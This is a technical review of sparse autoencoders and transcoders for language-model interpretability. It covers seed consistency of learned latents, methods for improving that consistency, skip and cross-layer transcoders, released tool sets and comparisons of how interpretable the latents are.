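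It is unclear whether the penalty helped with steering. Steering means adding a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, to push the text towards a concept. Among latents with a valid explanation, the success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid explanation, compared with none from the unpenalised SAE. If those latents count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate is 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to show an improvement with samples of this size.

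Gerasimov and colleagues tried a different change to the loss. Because unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, they gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little:

$$r^T(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

Here r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and λ is a small constant. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary squared error, and larger values give more weight to the low-variance directions. Raising α reduced the unstable share but substantially lowered the variance explained.

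### Training several SAEs together

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train N SAEs in parallel and penalise them for learning different decoder vectors:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\right)$$

MMCS is the average cosine similarity between each latent in one SAE and its nearest latent in the other. The penalty is zero when every latent has an exact counterpart. An SAE is also restarted from new weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

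They applied this to five SAEs with 3,072 latents each, trained on the output of GPT-2's first MLP. The reconstruction errors were:

| k | Trained separately | Trained together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% |

Marks and colleagues give the range as −21.21% to +7.89% because they divide by the new error instead of the old one. Error fell for the sparsest SAEs and rose for the least sparse ones.

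The SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, and all of them reconstructed poorly. GPT-2's next-token loss on the test text rose from 3.12 to between 9.4 and 10.8 when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the penalty would help a well-trained SAE.

It also does not show that the method removes seed dependence, because the penalty makes SAEs trained together agree. In the circle example, two SAEs trained together might both settle on 0°, 120° and 240°, while another pair settles on 60°, 180° and 300°. Testing for seed dependence requires checking whether separately trained groups agree with each other. Training N SAEs also takes about N times as much computing time as training one.

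### Putting latents in order

Matryoshka SAEs, which the ordered method extends, divide the latents into a few nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, take this to its limit by treating every latent as the end of its own group:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\|x - \sum_{j \le \ell} z_j d_j\Big\|^2$$

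Here z_j is the activation of latent j after TopK, d_j is its decoder vector, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to reconstructing x from the first ℓ latents alone.

The "lion" example from the previous section shows why this can help. The "lion" latent could write l + tg for any t without affecting the full reconstruction. If the general "starts with L" latent comes first and has to reconstruct "lion" alone, its activation of 1 − t gives an error of 1 + t², which is smallest at t = 0. This removes the ambiguity and keeps the general latent fully active on "lion". Putting the general latent first is also the better order if the other words starting with L are together more common than "lion".

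Wang and colleagues prove that the ordered loss recovers the true features in the right order, but only under conditions that already make the features unique except for their order. The seed experiments compared runs using Hungarian matching, which ignores order, so the theorem does not address the disagreement they measured.

The results on language models are mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the earliest latents in the ordered SAEs were more consistent across nine seeds than those in Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were much less consistent, and average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia 70M, the ordered SAEs were more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen groups only for about the first 128 latents, and they were less consistent than Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups. The ordered SAEs also took more compute to train and reconstructed Gemma's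 activations slightly less accurately, although Wang and colleagues think limited tuning may explain the lower accuracy.

### Pooling several runs

Combining trained SAEs doesn't require changing the loss. The simplest method, which *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) calls naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their initial weights. Ordinary bagging would also train each SAE on a different random sample of the data, but this is impractical with billions of activations.

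Averaging J SAEs gives one large SAE with J times as many latents and J times as many active latents. In the circle example, averaging the two runs gives six latents, two of them active, and lowers the error from 0.29 to 0.11. A single SAE with three latents, two of them active, can reach an error of about 0.01. Averaging therefore improves reconstruction but does not show which latents to trust.

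Gerasimov and colleagues instead build a dictionary of the usual size from the latents that recur most often:

1. Train several SAEs from different seeds and go through their decoder vectors one by one.
2. Add a vector to the pool only if its cosine with every vector already in the pool is below 0.7. This removes near-duplicates.
3. Estimate each pooled vector's reappearance probability from the same set of runs.
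4. Keep the 16,384 vectors with the highest probabilities and start a new SAE from them.
5. Train this SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as the original TopK SAE and had a substantially smaller share of unstable latents. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for this. When Gerasimov and colleagues started from the 16,384 least probable vectors instead, the SAE was worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

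They also compared the pooled SAE with a standard one on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful latents are:

| Test | What it measures | Standard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well the single best latent predicts a labelled property | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | How well explanations predict when latents are active | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing 20 latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
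| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 20 latents affects one class and spares the others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The first two scores improved slightly and the last two fell, the final one by 16%. The pooled latents are therefore a little easier to explain but slightly worse for intervening on specific concepts.

Pooling is the most promising of these methods for language models because it keeps reconstruction quality and most of the benchmark performance. Its main drawback is that it requires training several SAEs. It also discards features that few runs find, even though some of the unpaired latents in Pythia were interpretable. Researchers checking whether a certain kind of feature exists should search the whole pool, not just the 16,384 vectors that recur most often.

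The stability figures measure how often pooled latents recur in ordinary runs. Building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and comparing them would be a more direct test.

### The case for making consistency a priority

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency routinely, as they already do with reconstruction and sparsity. Their proposed metric, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average matched cosine described earlier.

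The practical argument for consistency is that if latents change between dictionaries, researchers must repeat the laborious work of labelling them for each new one. Inconsistency also makes it hard to replicate circuits and to trust explanations from a company that trains SAEs on private data. Steering a model or deleting knowledge by changing individual latents also assumes that those latents are well defined.

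They reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M's residual stream, and present this as evidence that SAEs are not inevitably inconsistent. This is close to a best case, because they chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE.

Latents that were active more often were more consistent. The average cosine was 0.514 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.964 for those active more than 26,700 times. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar explanations. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the similarity of explanations at 8.28 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs with cosines below about 0.11.

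Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' study had many rarely active latents, which matched poorly and lowered the average. Settings can therefore change which type of SAE looks more consistent.

Song and colleagues accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration, but say that claims about causes or safety need measured stability. That distinction is reasonable, but their argument is weaker where it treats PW-MCC as a stand-in for finding the true features.

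### When runs agree on the wrong answer

Giving every run the same seed is the simplest way to make them agree, but that agreement reveals nothing about the model. A training constraint can have the same effect less visibly. If a rule required one latent in the circle example to point at 0°, every run would learn 0°, 120° and 240°, and PW-MCC would be 1, even though the data would give no reason to prefer those directions over any others.

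Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections from the same seed. The average matched cosine over the whole dictionary was 0.8, and the latents were in almost the same order. The researchers suspect this is because training barely moves the later latents from their starting weights.

Song and colleagues ran simulations on synthetic data with known true features. Runs usually agreed with each other less than they matched the true features, so they call PW-MCC a practical lower bound on that match. With 80 latents for 800 true features, for example, agreement between runs was 0.60 and the match with the true features was 0.75.

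The bound does not always hold. Wang and colleagues generated activations with 80 entries from 100 features, five active at a time, with some features much more common than others. They trained each type of SAE from ten seeds:

| Method | Agreement between runs | Match with true features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
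| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

Features from different TopK runs matched each other more closely than they matched the true features, so the runs had some errors in common. TopK also had higher agreement between runs than Matryoshka with fixed groups, although the Matryoshka features matched the true features slightly better.

Marks and colleagues found shared mistakes in individual latents. With 512 true features, latents that were more similar across two TopK SAEs were generally closer to a true feature (correlation 0.625). But in some runs, about 15 latents per SAE (3%) closely matched a latent in the other SAE and no true feature. These latents were rarely active. SAEs trained with the joint penalty and restarts did not have this cluster, so in this case the method removed false agreement instead of creating it.

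The ordered SAE is also a counterexample to the worry, since it improved both agreement and recovery. But the artificial features were strictly ordered by frequency, which is the structure the method is designed to find. In a second simulation with 32 features, the ordered SAE was about as consistent as the strongest alternatives but had a higher reconstruction error.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test for archetypal SAEs, using collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20. They measured how accurately the best single latent for each object showed whether it was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94% and the TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would score 56% to 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAE did only modestly better than that. The archetypal constraint therefore seems to have helped find real objects, at least when the dictionary had exactly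 one latent per object.

None of these tests settles the matter for language models, because nobody has a list of true features to compare with. They do show that agreement between runs is useful evidence, but much weaker if the training method pushed the runs towards the same answer.

### What to report about individual latents

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and the shares of dead and duplicate latents alongside reconstruction loss. It also advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. A finding that rests on particular latents needs more specific evidence:

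- **How often each latent recurs.** Researchers should give the number of new runs with a match, the total number of runs, and the encoder and decoder cosines. Three matches in three new runs are weak evidence, because a latent with a reappearance probability of only 0.37 would achieve that 5% of the time. Ten out of ten would put the probability above about 0.74 by the same standard.
- **How often it is active.** Rare latents recur less, so a researcher should compare a latent's recurrence with that of others that fire about as often.
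- **What happens when someone intervenes on it.** The review suggests testing whether removing the latent removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. Repeating the removal with the matched latent from another run would show whether the effect depends on the seed.
- **What the runs had in common.** Shared starting weights, text order, cluster averages or a joint penalty can all raise agreement. When training links several SAEs, the comparison should be between separately trained groups.

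A latent that does not recur can still support a finding about the model's behaviour if the interventions work. But the researcher should describe the finding as a result about that direction in activation space and not assume that another SAE will have a latent for it.

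## Transcoders and the skip connection

The training methods above change how an SAE learns, but its task stays the same: to reproduce its own input. A transcoder has a different task. It receives the vector x that enters an MLP and has to predict the vector y = MLP(x) that comes out. For the same MLP, the two models and their losses are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SAE:}\quad & \hat{y} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ey + e) + d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 \\
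\text{Transcoder:}\quad & \hat{y} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e) + d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

An SAE and a transcoder have the same target, y, and the same bottleneck of k active latents, and differ only in the encoder's input. With enough active latents, an SAE could reach a low loss by copying y from its input, but a transcoder can't because its input doesn't include y.

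For example, suppose that a and b measure how strongly x represents "this token is a year" and "this text is inside brackets". The MLP writes v · ReLU(a + b − 1), where the direction v represents "year in a citation". An SAE on the output can have a latent that reads v and writes v. This latent is active at the right times, but its weights don't show that it depends on years or brackets. A transcoder latent can read a + b with a bias of −1 and write v, so its weights contain the whole rule.

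Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) made the first detailed study of transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. They credit the idea to a 2023 code library, where such models were called "MLP stretchers", and to a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

### Reading circuits from the weights

To study how one feature leads to another, researchers can also train SAEs on both sides of an MLP. But an input latent affects an output latent through all the MLP's neurons, whose responses depend on the rest of the input. In the example, a small increase in *a* has no effect when *a* + *b* is below 1 and raises the output by the same amount when it is above 1. An experiment on one text therefore measures the strength of the connection for that text only. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that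 a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one input, but who still doesn't know whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames would too.

A transcoder takes the neurons out of the path. Later MLPs read what a latent writes to the residual stream, so latent i in one layer contributes directly to the score of latent j in a later layer by

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

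where z_i(x) is the activation of latent i on this text, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of latent j. If d_i · e_j is 0.5 and the earlier latent is active at strength 3, it adds 1.5 to the later score. On a text where the earlier latent is off, it adds nothing. The 0.5 is the same for every text, and a researcher can compute it without running the model.

Two complications are that models rescale the residual stream before each MLP by a factor that depends on the text, and that attention moves information between tokens in patterns that also depend on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention patterns on a given text as fixed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, fixes both the attention patterns and the rescaling factors. The fixed connections describe the transcoder, and they describe the MLP only as far as the transcoder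 imitates it faithfully.

The same multiplication works for the model's vocabulary. Each token enters the model as a vector, and the dot product of that vector with a latent's encoder vector measures how much the token contributes to the latent's activation. For one latent in GPT-2's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

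To test how much this method reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random latents in GPT-2's ninth layer and tried to work out what they respond to from the weights and the latents' activations on text the researchers could not see. They traced one latent's activity on a token to latents in earlier layers for a semicolon at the same position, a year one token before, a surname two tokens before and an opening bracket six tokens before. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then looked at the texts that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

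The researchers could still infer many words of the hidden text from which first-layer latents were active, since these latents mostly respond to single tokens. In six of their case studies, they therefore also avoided using the first-layer activations.

Fixed connections can be hard to interpret in a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found that they were often less interpretable than the connections on a particular prompt, because of interference between weights. Under superposition, two latents that are never active on the same text can still have a sizeable dot product. When the researchers kept only the Claude 3.5 Haiku latents that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, most of the remaining connections made sense.

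### The skip connection

Part of what an MLP does may involve no threshold at all. It might scale or rotate some of its input in the same way for every token, and a plain transcoder has to spend latents on this. The skip transcoder that Paulo and colleagues proposed adds a matrix that leads straight from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder matrices, written E and D above. W_skip is a square matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the vectors, so it is 768 × 768 for Pythia 160M.

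W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the average MLP output, so the model initially outputs that average for every input and explains none of the variance. SAEs usually start with the decoder set to the transpose of the encoder, which makes sense because they reconstruct their input. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, explain that there is no reason to start a transcoder this way, because it does not approximate the identity function. They also drop the requirement that decoder vectors have length 1.

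Paulo and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens per model with k set to 32, 64 or 128, and minimised the mean squared error with no auxiliary loss. They used the Pile for the Pythia models, and RedPajama v2, a web text collection, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Because the decoder starts at zero, the first training step changes the decoder and the skip matrix but not the encoder, which begins to learn on the second. The skip matrix and the latents then learn together, so the matrix won't necessarily end up as the best linear approximation of the MLP, with the latents covering the remainder. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the matrix with such an approximation in future work.

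### Why a few latents cannot imitate a linear map

The main argument for the skip path is about rank, the number of independent directions in which the output of a linear map can vary. Take the set S of k latents that TopK keeps for some input. While x changes too little to alter that set, a plain transcoder computes

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} d_i e_i^T\Big)x + \text{constant}$$

Each term in the sum has rank 1, so the whole map has rank at most k. An MLP with ReLU neurons is also linear as long as the same neurons stay active, but its rank can be as high as the number of active neurons or the width of the vectors, whichever is smaller. A modified form of the argument holds for MLPs with smoother activation functions.

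Consider a layer of width 768 that computes

$$y = Ax + v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x - 1)$$

where A has full rank, 768. A skip transcoder can match it exactly by setting W_skip = A and using one latent with encoder vector w, bias −1 and decoder vector v. When w·x is below 1, that latent has a negative score, and idle latents with a score of zero take its place in the top k.

Without the skip path, 32 active latents give a map of rank at most 32. Even where the ReLU term is zero and the layer computes only Ax, the transcoder misses at least 736 of the 768 dimensions. An exact match would take at least 768 active latents, which is no longer sparse. Latents that only approximate A also leave fewer slots for the layer's response to w, which is the one interesting thing the layer does.

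A limit on rank does not strictly limit accuracy, because different inputs can activate different latents. Suppose A is the identity matrix and the inputs spread evenly in all directions. A single set of 32 latents then captures at most 32/768, about 4%, of the variance. A transcoder that picks the 32 closest of 32,768 random directions for each input captures roughly a third. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions and the linear part of a real MLP may be smaller, so the example exaggerates the problem. In the trained models, the skip path still lowered reconstruction error without lowering the interpretability scores.

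The skip matrix adds few weights. With 32,768 latents and 768-dimensional vectors, the encoder and decoder together have about 50.3 million weights. The skip matrix has 768² = 589,824, about 1.2% as many, and this percentage falls as the dictionary grows.

The drawback is that the skip path is dense. Each latent is inactive on most tokens, but the skip matrix acts on every token and connects every input entry to every output entry. Interpretability scores cover only the latents, so the latents could look clearer partly because some of the layer's computation has moved into the unexplained skip matrix. Paulo and colleagues leave analyzing this matrix to later work and suggest using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a ranked list of maps, each of which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction.

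The skip path is easier to handle in circuit analysis because it is linear. Suppose latent i in layer 3 writes d_i, and the transcoder for layer 4 has skip matrix W. For each unit of latent i's activation, the matrix adds W d_i to the stream, which adds z_i(x) (e_j · W d_i) to latent i's total contribution to latent j in layer 5. Apart from the rescaling factors, this term is still the product of a number that depends on the text and one that does not. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for reconstructing circuits because of their lower error, but ran no circuit experiments.

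### From one MLP to the residual stream

The vector that leaves an MLP is added to the stream that entered it, so a skip transcoder needs only one change to predict the stream after the MLP:

$$x + f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2$$

Adding the identity matrix I to the skip matrix turns a skip transcoder into what Paulo and colleagues call a "residual stream transcoder", with no further training. The conversion is exact if the transcoder's input x is the residual stream itself. If the input is the rescaled stream, the added matrix has to undo the rescaling. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the result leaves out what attention adds.

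Even when it is exact, the converted model differs from a residual stream SAE, whose latents have to account for everything in the stream, including what earlier layers put there. The converted transcoder passes the earlier layers' contributions through the dense path, so its latents still describe only what one MLP adds.

Paulo and colleagues recommend that anyone training more than one sparse coder on a model consider transcoders on the MLPs instead of SAEs on the residual stream. They cite Balagansky and colleagues, who found that SAEs on nearby layers of the stream learn very similar features, which wastes computing power, while SAEs on nearby MLPs learn different ones. The shared seed in Google's SAEs may explain some of that similarity, but the basic reasoning still holds because most of the stream's content is the same from one layer to the next.

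Paulo and colleagues think the only disadvantage of transcoders is that they need a particular component to imitate. This matters because even a full set of MLP transcoders covers nothing that attention computes, whereas a residual stream SAE can pick up features that attention wrote. They also could not adapt two benchmarks, on removing knowledge and erasing concepts, to transcoders because both need latents that contain all the information at a position in the stream. SAEs are therefore still useful for finding everything the model represents at some point, while transcoders are better for studying how MLPs produce it.

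### Cross-layer transcoders

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extended transcoders in a different direction. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and a^ℓ holds the activations of the latents there, then

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

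All layers train together on

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The vector W_dec,i^ℓ concatenates all the decoder vectors of latent i. Because the penalty includes the length of this vector, the decoder vectors do not need the fixed length that the usual L1 method requires. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active latents than the L1 norm is.

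The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is shorter circuits. MLPs in successive layers often amplify the same feature, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent for it each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1. For graphs of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

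A skip path can address part of the same problem. Suppose a latent in layer 1 writes the direction c for "Copenhagen", and the MLP in layer 5 adds another 0.5c whenever c is in the stream. The three designs represent this differently:

| Design | How it represents the amplification in layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | A second Copenhagen latent in layer 5 reads c and writes 0.5c |
| Skip transcoder | The skip matrix of layer 5 maps c to 0.5c, with no latent |
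| Cross-layer transcoder | The latent in layer 1 has an extra decoder vector, 0.5c, for layer 5 |

The skip matrix works here only because the amplification is the same for every input. If the MLP amplified c only above some threshold, the transcoder would need a latent at layer 5.

Cross-layer transcoders need a decoder matrix for every pair of layers. The smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 layers with an MLP, so it needs 153 matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. The largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million latents for this model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, so its shorter circuits can be misleading.

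### Which kinds researchers have released

In May 2025, Anthropic released a code library that lets outside researchers use its circuit method (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the library finds circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. The library accepts per-layer and cross-layer transcoders from any training code. They note that cross-layer transcoders give sparser circuits but are harder to train. EleutherAI released its own implementation at around the same time.

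Hanna and colleagues provide open per-layer transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define them without a skip path in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and use them to study whether models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". Its circuit contains latents for "accountant" that feed into latents promoting "an". Switching off such planning latents made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and circuits, lists open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

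Google adopted skip transcoders on the largest scale in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse coders for its Gemma 3 models that Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025. The collection has transcoders for every layer of all five models, each with and without the skip path (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). McDougall and colleagues attribute the skip design to Dunefsky and colleagues, but the transcoder equations in that work have no skip term, and Paulo and colleagues present the skip design as their own proposal.

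These are the main sets of transcoders and the models they cover:

| Source | Models | Type | Skip path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and 1.4B | Per-layer | No |
| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia 160M and 410M, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | Yes, and a version without for Pythia 160M |
| Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer, with per-layer for comparison | No |
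| Quirke and colleagues | SmolLM2 135M and 1.7B | Per-layer | Yes |
| Hanna and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | No |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer for all, cross-layer for 270M and 1B | Both versions |

The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although the technical paper lists them only for the two smallest models. The card may reuse a general description, so it is worth checking the files before relying on cross-layer transcoders for the 4B model.

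McDougall and colleagues use a skip path because it models the linear part of an MLP without using up latents and lets the decoder concentrate on what is new or nonlinear in that layer. They also add skip matrices to their cross-layer transcoders, each mapping one layer's input to the same layer's output. In both designs, the skip path improved reconstruction at a given number of active latents. It also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from a single prompt on Gemma 3 1B.

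Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. The technical paper describes more interest in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange model behaviour. The size of the release therefore does not mean that Google expects much more from new designs.

Gemma Scope 2 can also be used to study seed dependence. Unlike the first Gemma Scope, it includes SAEs and transcoders trained with extra random seeds, for four layers of each model at one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Anyone can therefore apply the matching tests to skip transcoders on a much larger model than Pythia 160M without training their own transcoders.

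## Whether skip transcoders give more interpretable latents

To test whether transcoder latents are easier to explain than SAE latents, Paulo and colleagues trained both on the MLPs of Pythia, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 8 billion tokens per run, with k from 32 to 128, and scored about 500 latents with EleutherAI's pipeline. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and made the predictions used to test those explanations.

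Pythia 160M is the most informative case because Paulo and colleagues also trained a transcoder without the skip path on it. This separates the effect of predicting the MLP's output from its input from the effect of the extra matrix. These are the results at k = 32:

| Sparse coder on Pythia 160M | Fuzzing score | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
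| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

The scoring model was wrong about a quarter of the time with the SAE's explanations and about one time in seven with the skip transcoder's. The plain transcoder achieves 10.8 points of this 11.8-point improvement, so nearly all of the gain comes from the change of task.

The loss figures follow a different order. The plain transcoder increases Pythia's loss by about 12% more than the SAE does, as expected, since the SAE's input is the vector it has to reproduce. The skip transcoder's loss increase is a third lower than the SAE's and about 40% lower than the plain transcoder's. If Pythia's normal loss were 3, the SAE would add 0.033, the plain transcoder 0.037 and the skip transcoder 0.022.

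### What the comparison held equal

The three sparse coders in the table have the same number of latents and the same k, so if no latents are dead, the average latent fires equally often in all three. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, for example, it fires once every 1,024 tokens. The transcoders therefore can't have done better simply because their latents fire less often on average, although some may still fire far more or less often than that.

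The sparse coders did not have equal losses. This matters because raising k usually makes a sparse coder more accurate, and may also make its latents harder or easier to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore plot the interpretability score against the loss increase and compare the curves, rather than comparing pairs of sparse coders with the same loss.

At k = 32, the skip transcoder has a higher score and a lower loss than the SAE, so it is better however the two are weighted. The plain transcoder has a higher score than the SAE but also a higher loss, so these two points alone don't show which is better.

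An SAE as inaccurate as the plain transcoder would probably need a k below 32, which is outside the range Paulo and colleagues tested. The SAE would need a larger k to match the skip transcoder's loss of 0.73%. Exact matching could change the size of the gap on Pythia, but I doubt it would overturn the result, because a modest change in k would have to remove 11 or 12 points.

Earlier evidence also favored transcoders, but less strongly. Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that plain transcoders were at least on par with SAEs in interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness to the model.

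### The weak SAEs on Gemma

For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the comparison covers only SAEs and skip transcoders. On Gemma, the SAEs explain 17% to 22% of the variance of the MLP output, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders. A gap this wide may mean the SAEs trained badly, in which case the result shows only that skip transcoders beat these particular SAEs.

A better SAE was probably possible. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's public SAE for the MLP output at layer 13 of the same model, which has about 16,000 latents, explained 69.9% of the variance. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Google's SAEs use JumpReLU and may have a different number of active latents. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

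Ye and colleagues also evaluated Google's transcoder for that layer, which has the same number of latents as the SAE. The third column in this table is a baseline with no trained dictionary at all. It uses the MLP's own neurons and keeps only the ten largest activations for each token:

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Ten largest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 0.160 |
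| Explanation score | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.772 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.045 |
| Interpretable to a person, out of 50 | 15 | 27 | 18 |
| Conceptual, out of 50 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

As on Pythia, the plain transcoder reconstructs less accurately than the SAE. Its average explanation score is only 0.008 higher, while Ye and colleagues report a spread of about ±0.27 around each average. So the transcoder's latents were not measurably easier for a language model to explain than those of an SAE that reconstructs well.

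The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Pythia figures are fuzzing scores, while Ye and colleagues used a score closer to detection, which van der Ben and colleagues found more reliable than fuzzing. A comparison based on detection is therefore easier to trust, and here it shows almost no difference.

The human ratings in the last two rows favour the transcoder more clearly. One of the researchers examined 50 randomly chosen latents from each method, along with the ten texts that activated each latent most strongly, without knowing which method it came from. The researcher could make sense of 27 transcoder latents and 15 SAE latents, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. However, ten of the transcoder's twelve extra latents were what Ye and colleagues call superficial, meaning they respond to a particular word, punctuation or digits.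 The transcoder had 11 latents that respond to a concept such as a topic or sentiment, and the SAE had 9.

This suggests an explanation for the fuzzing results on Pythia. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe, and fuzzing rewards explanations that name the right tokens. If transcoders have more single-word latents, their fuzzing scores will be higher even if they find no more concepts than SAEs do. In that case, being easier to explain would not imply being more meaningful. Single-word latents are still useful, since a network may really have a component that responds to one word.

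The rating is limited because one person judged 50 latents per method at one layer. In a second test, the rater saw the same kind of examples and tried to identify which of four methods each latent came from. The rater was right for 13% of SAE latents and 18% of transcoder latents, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

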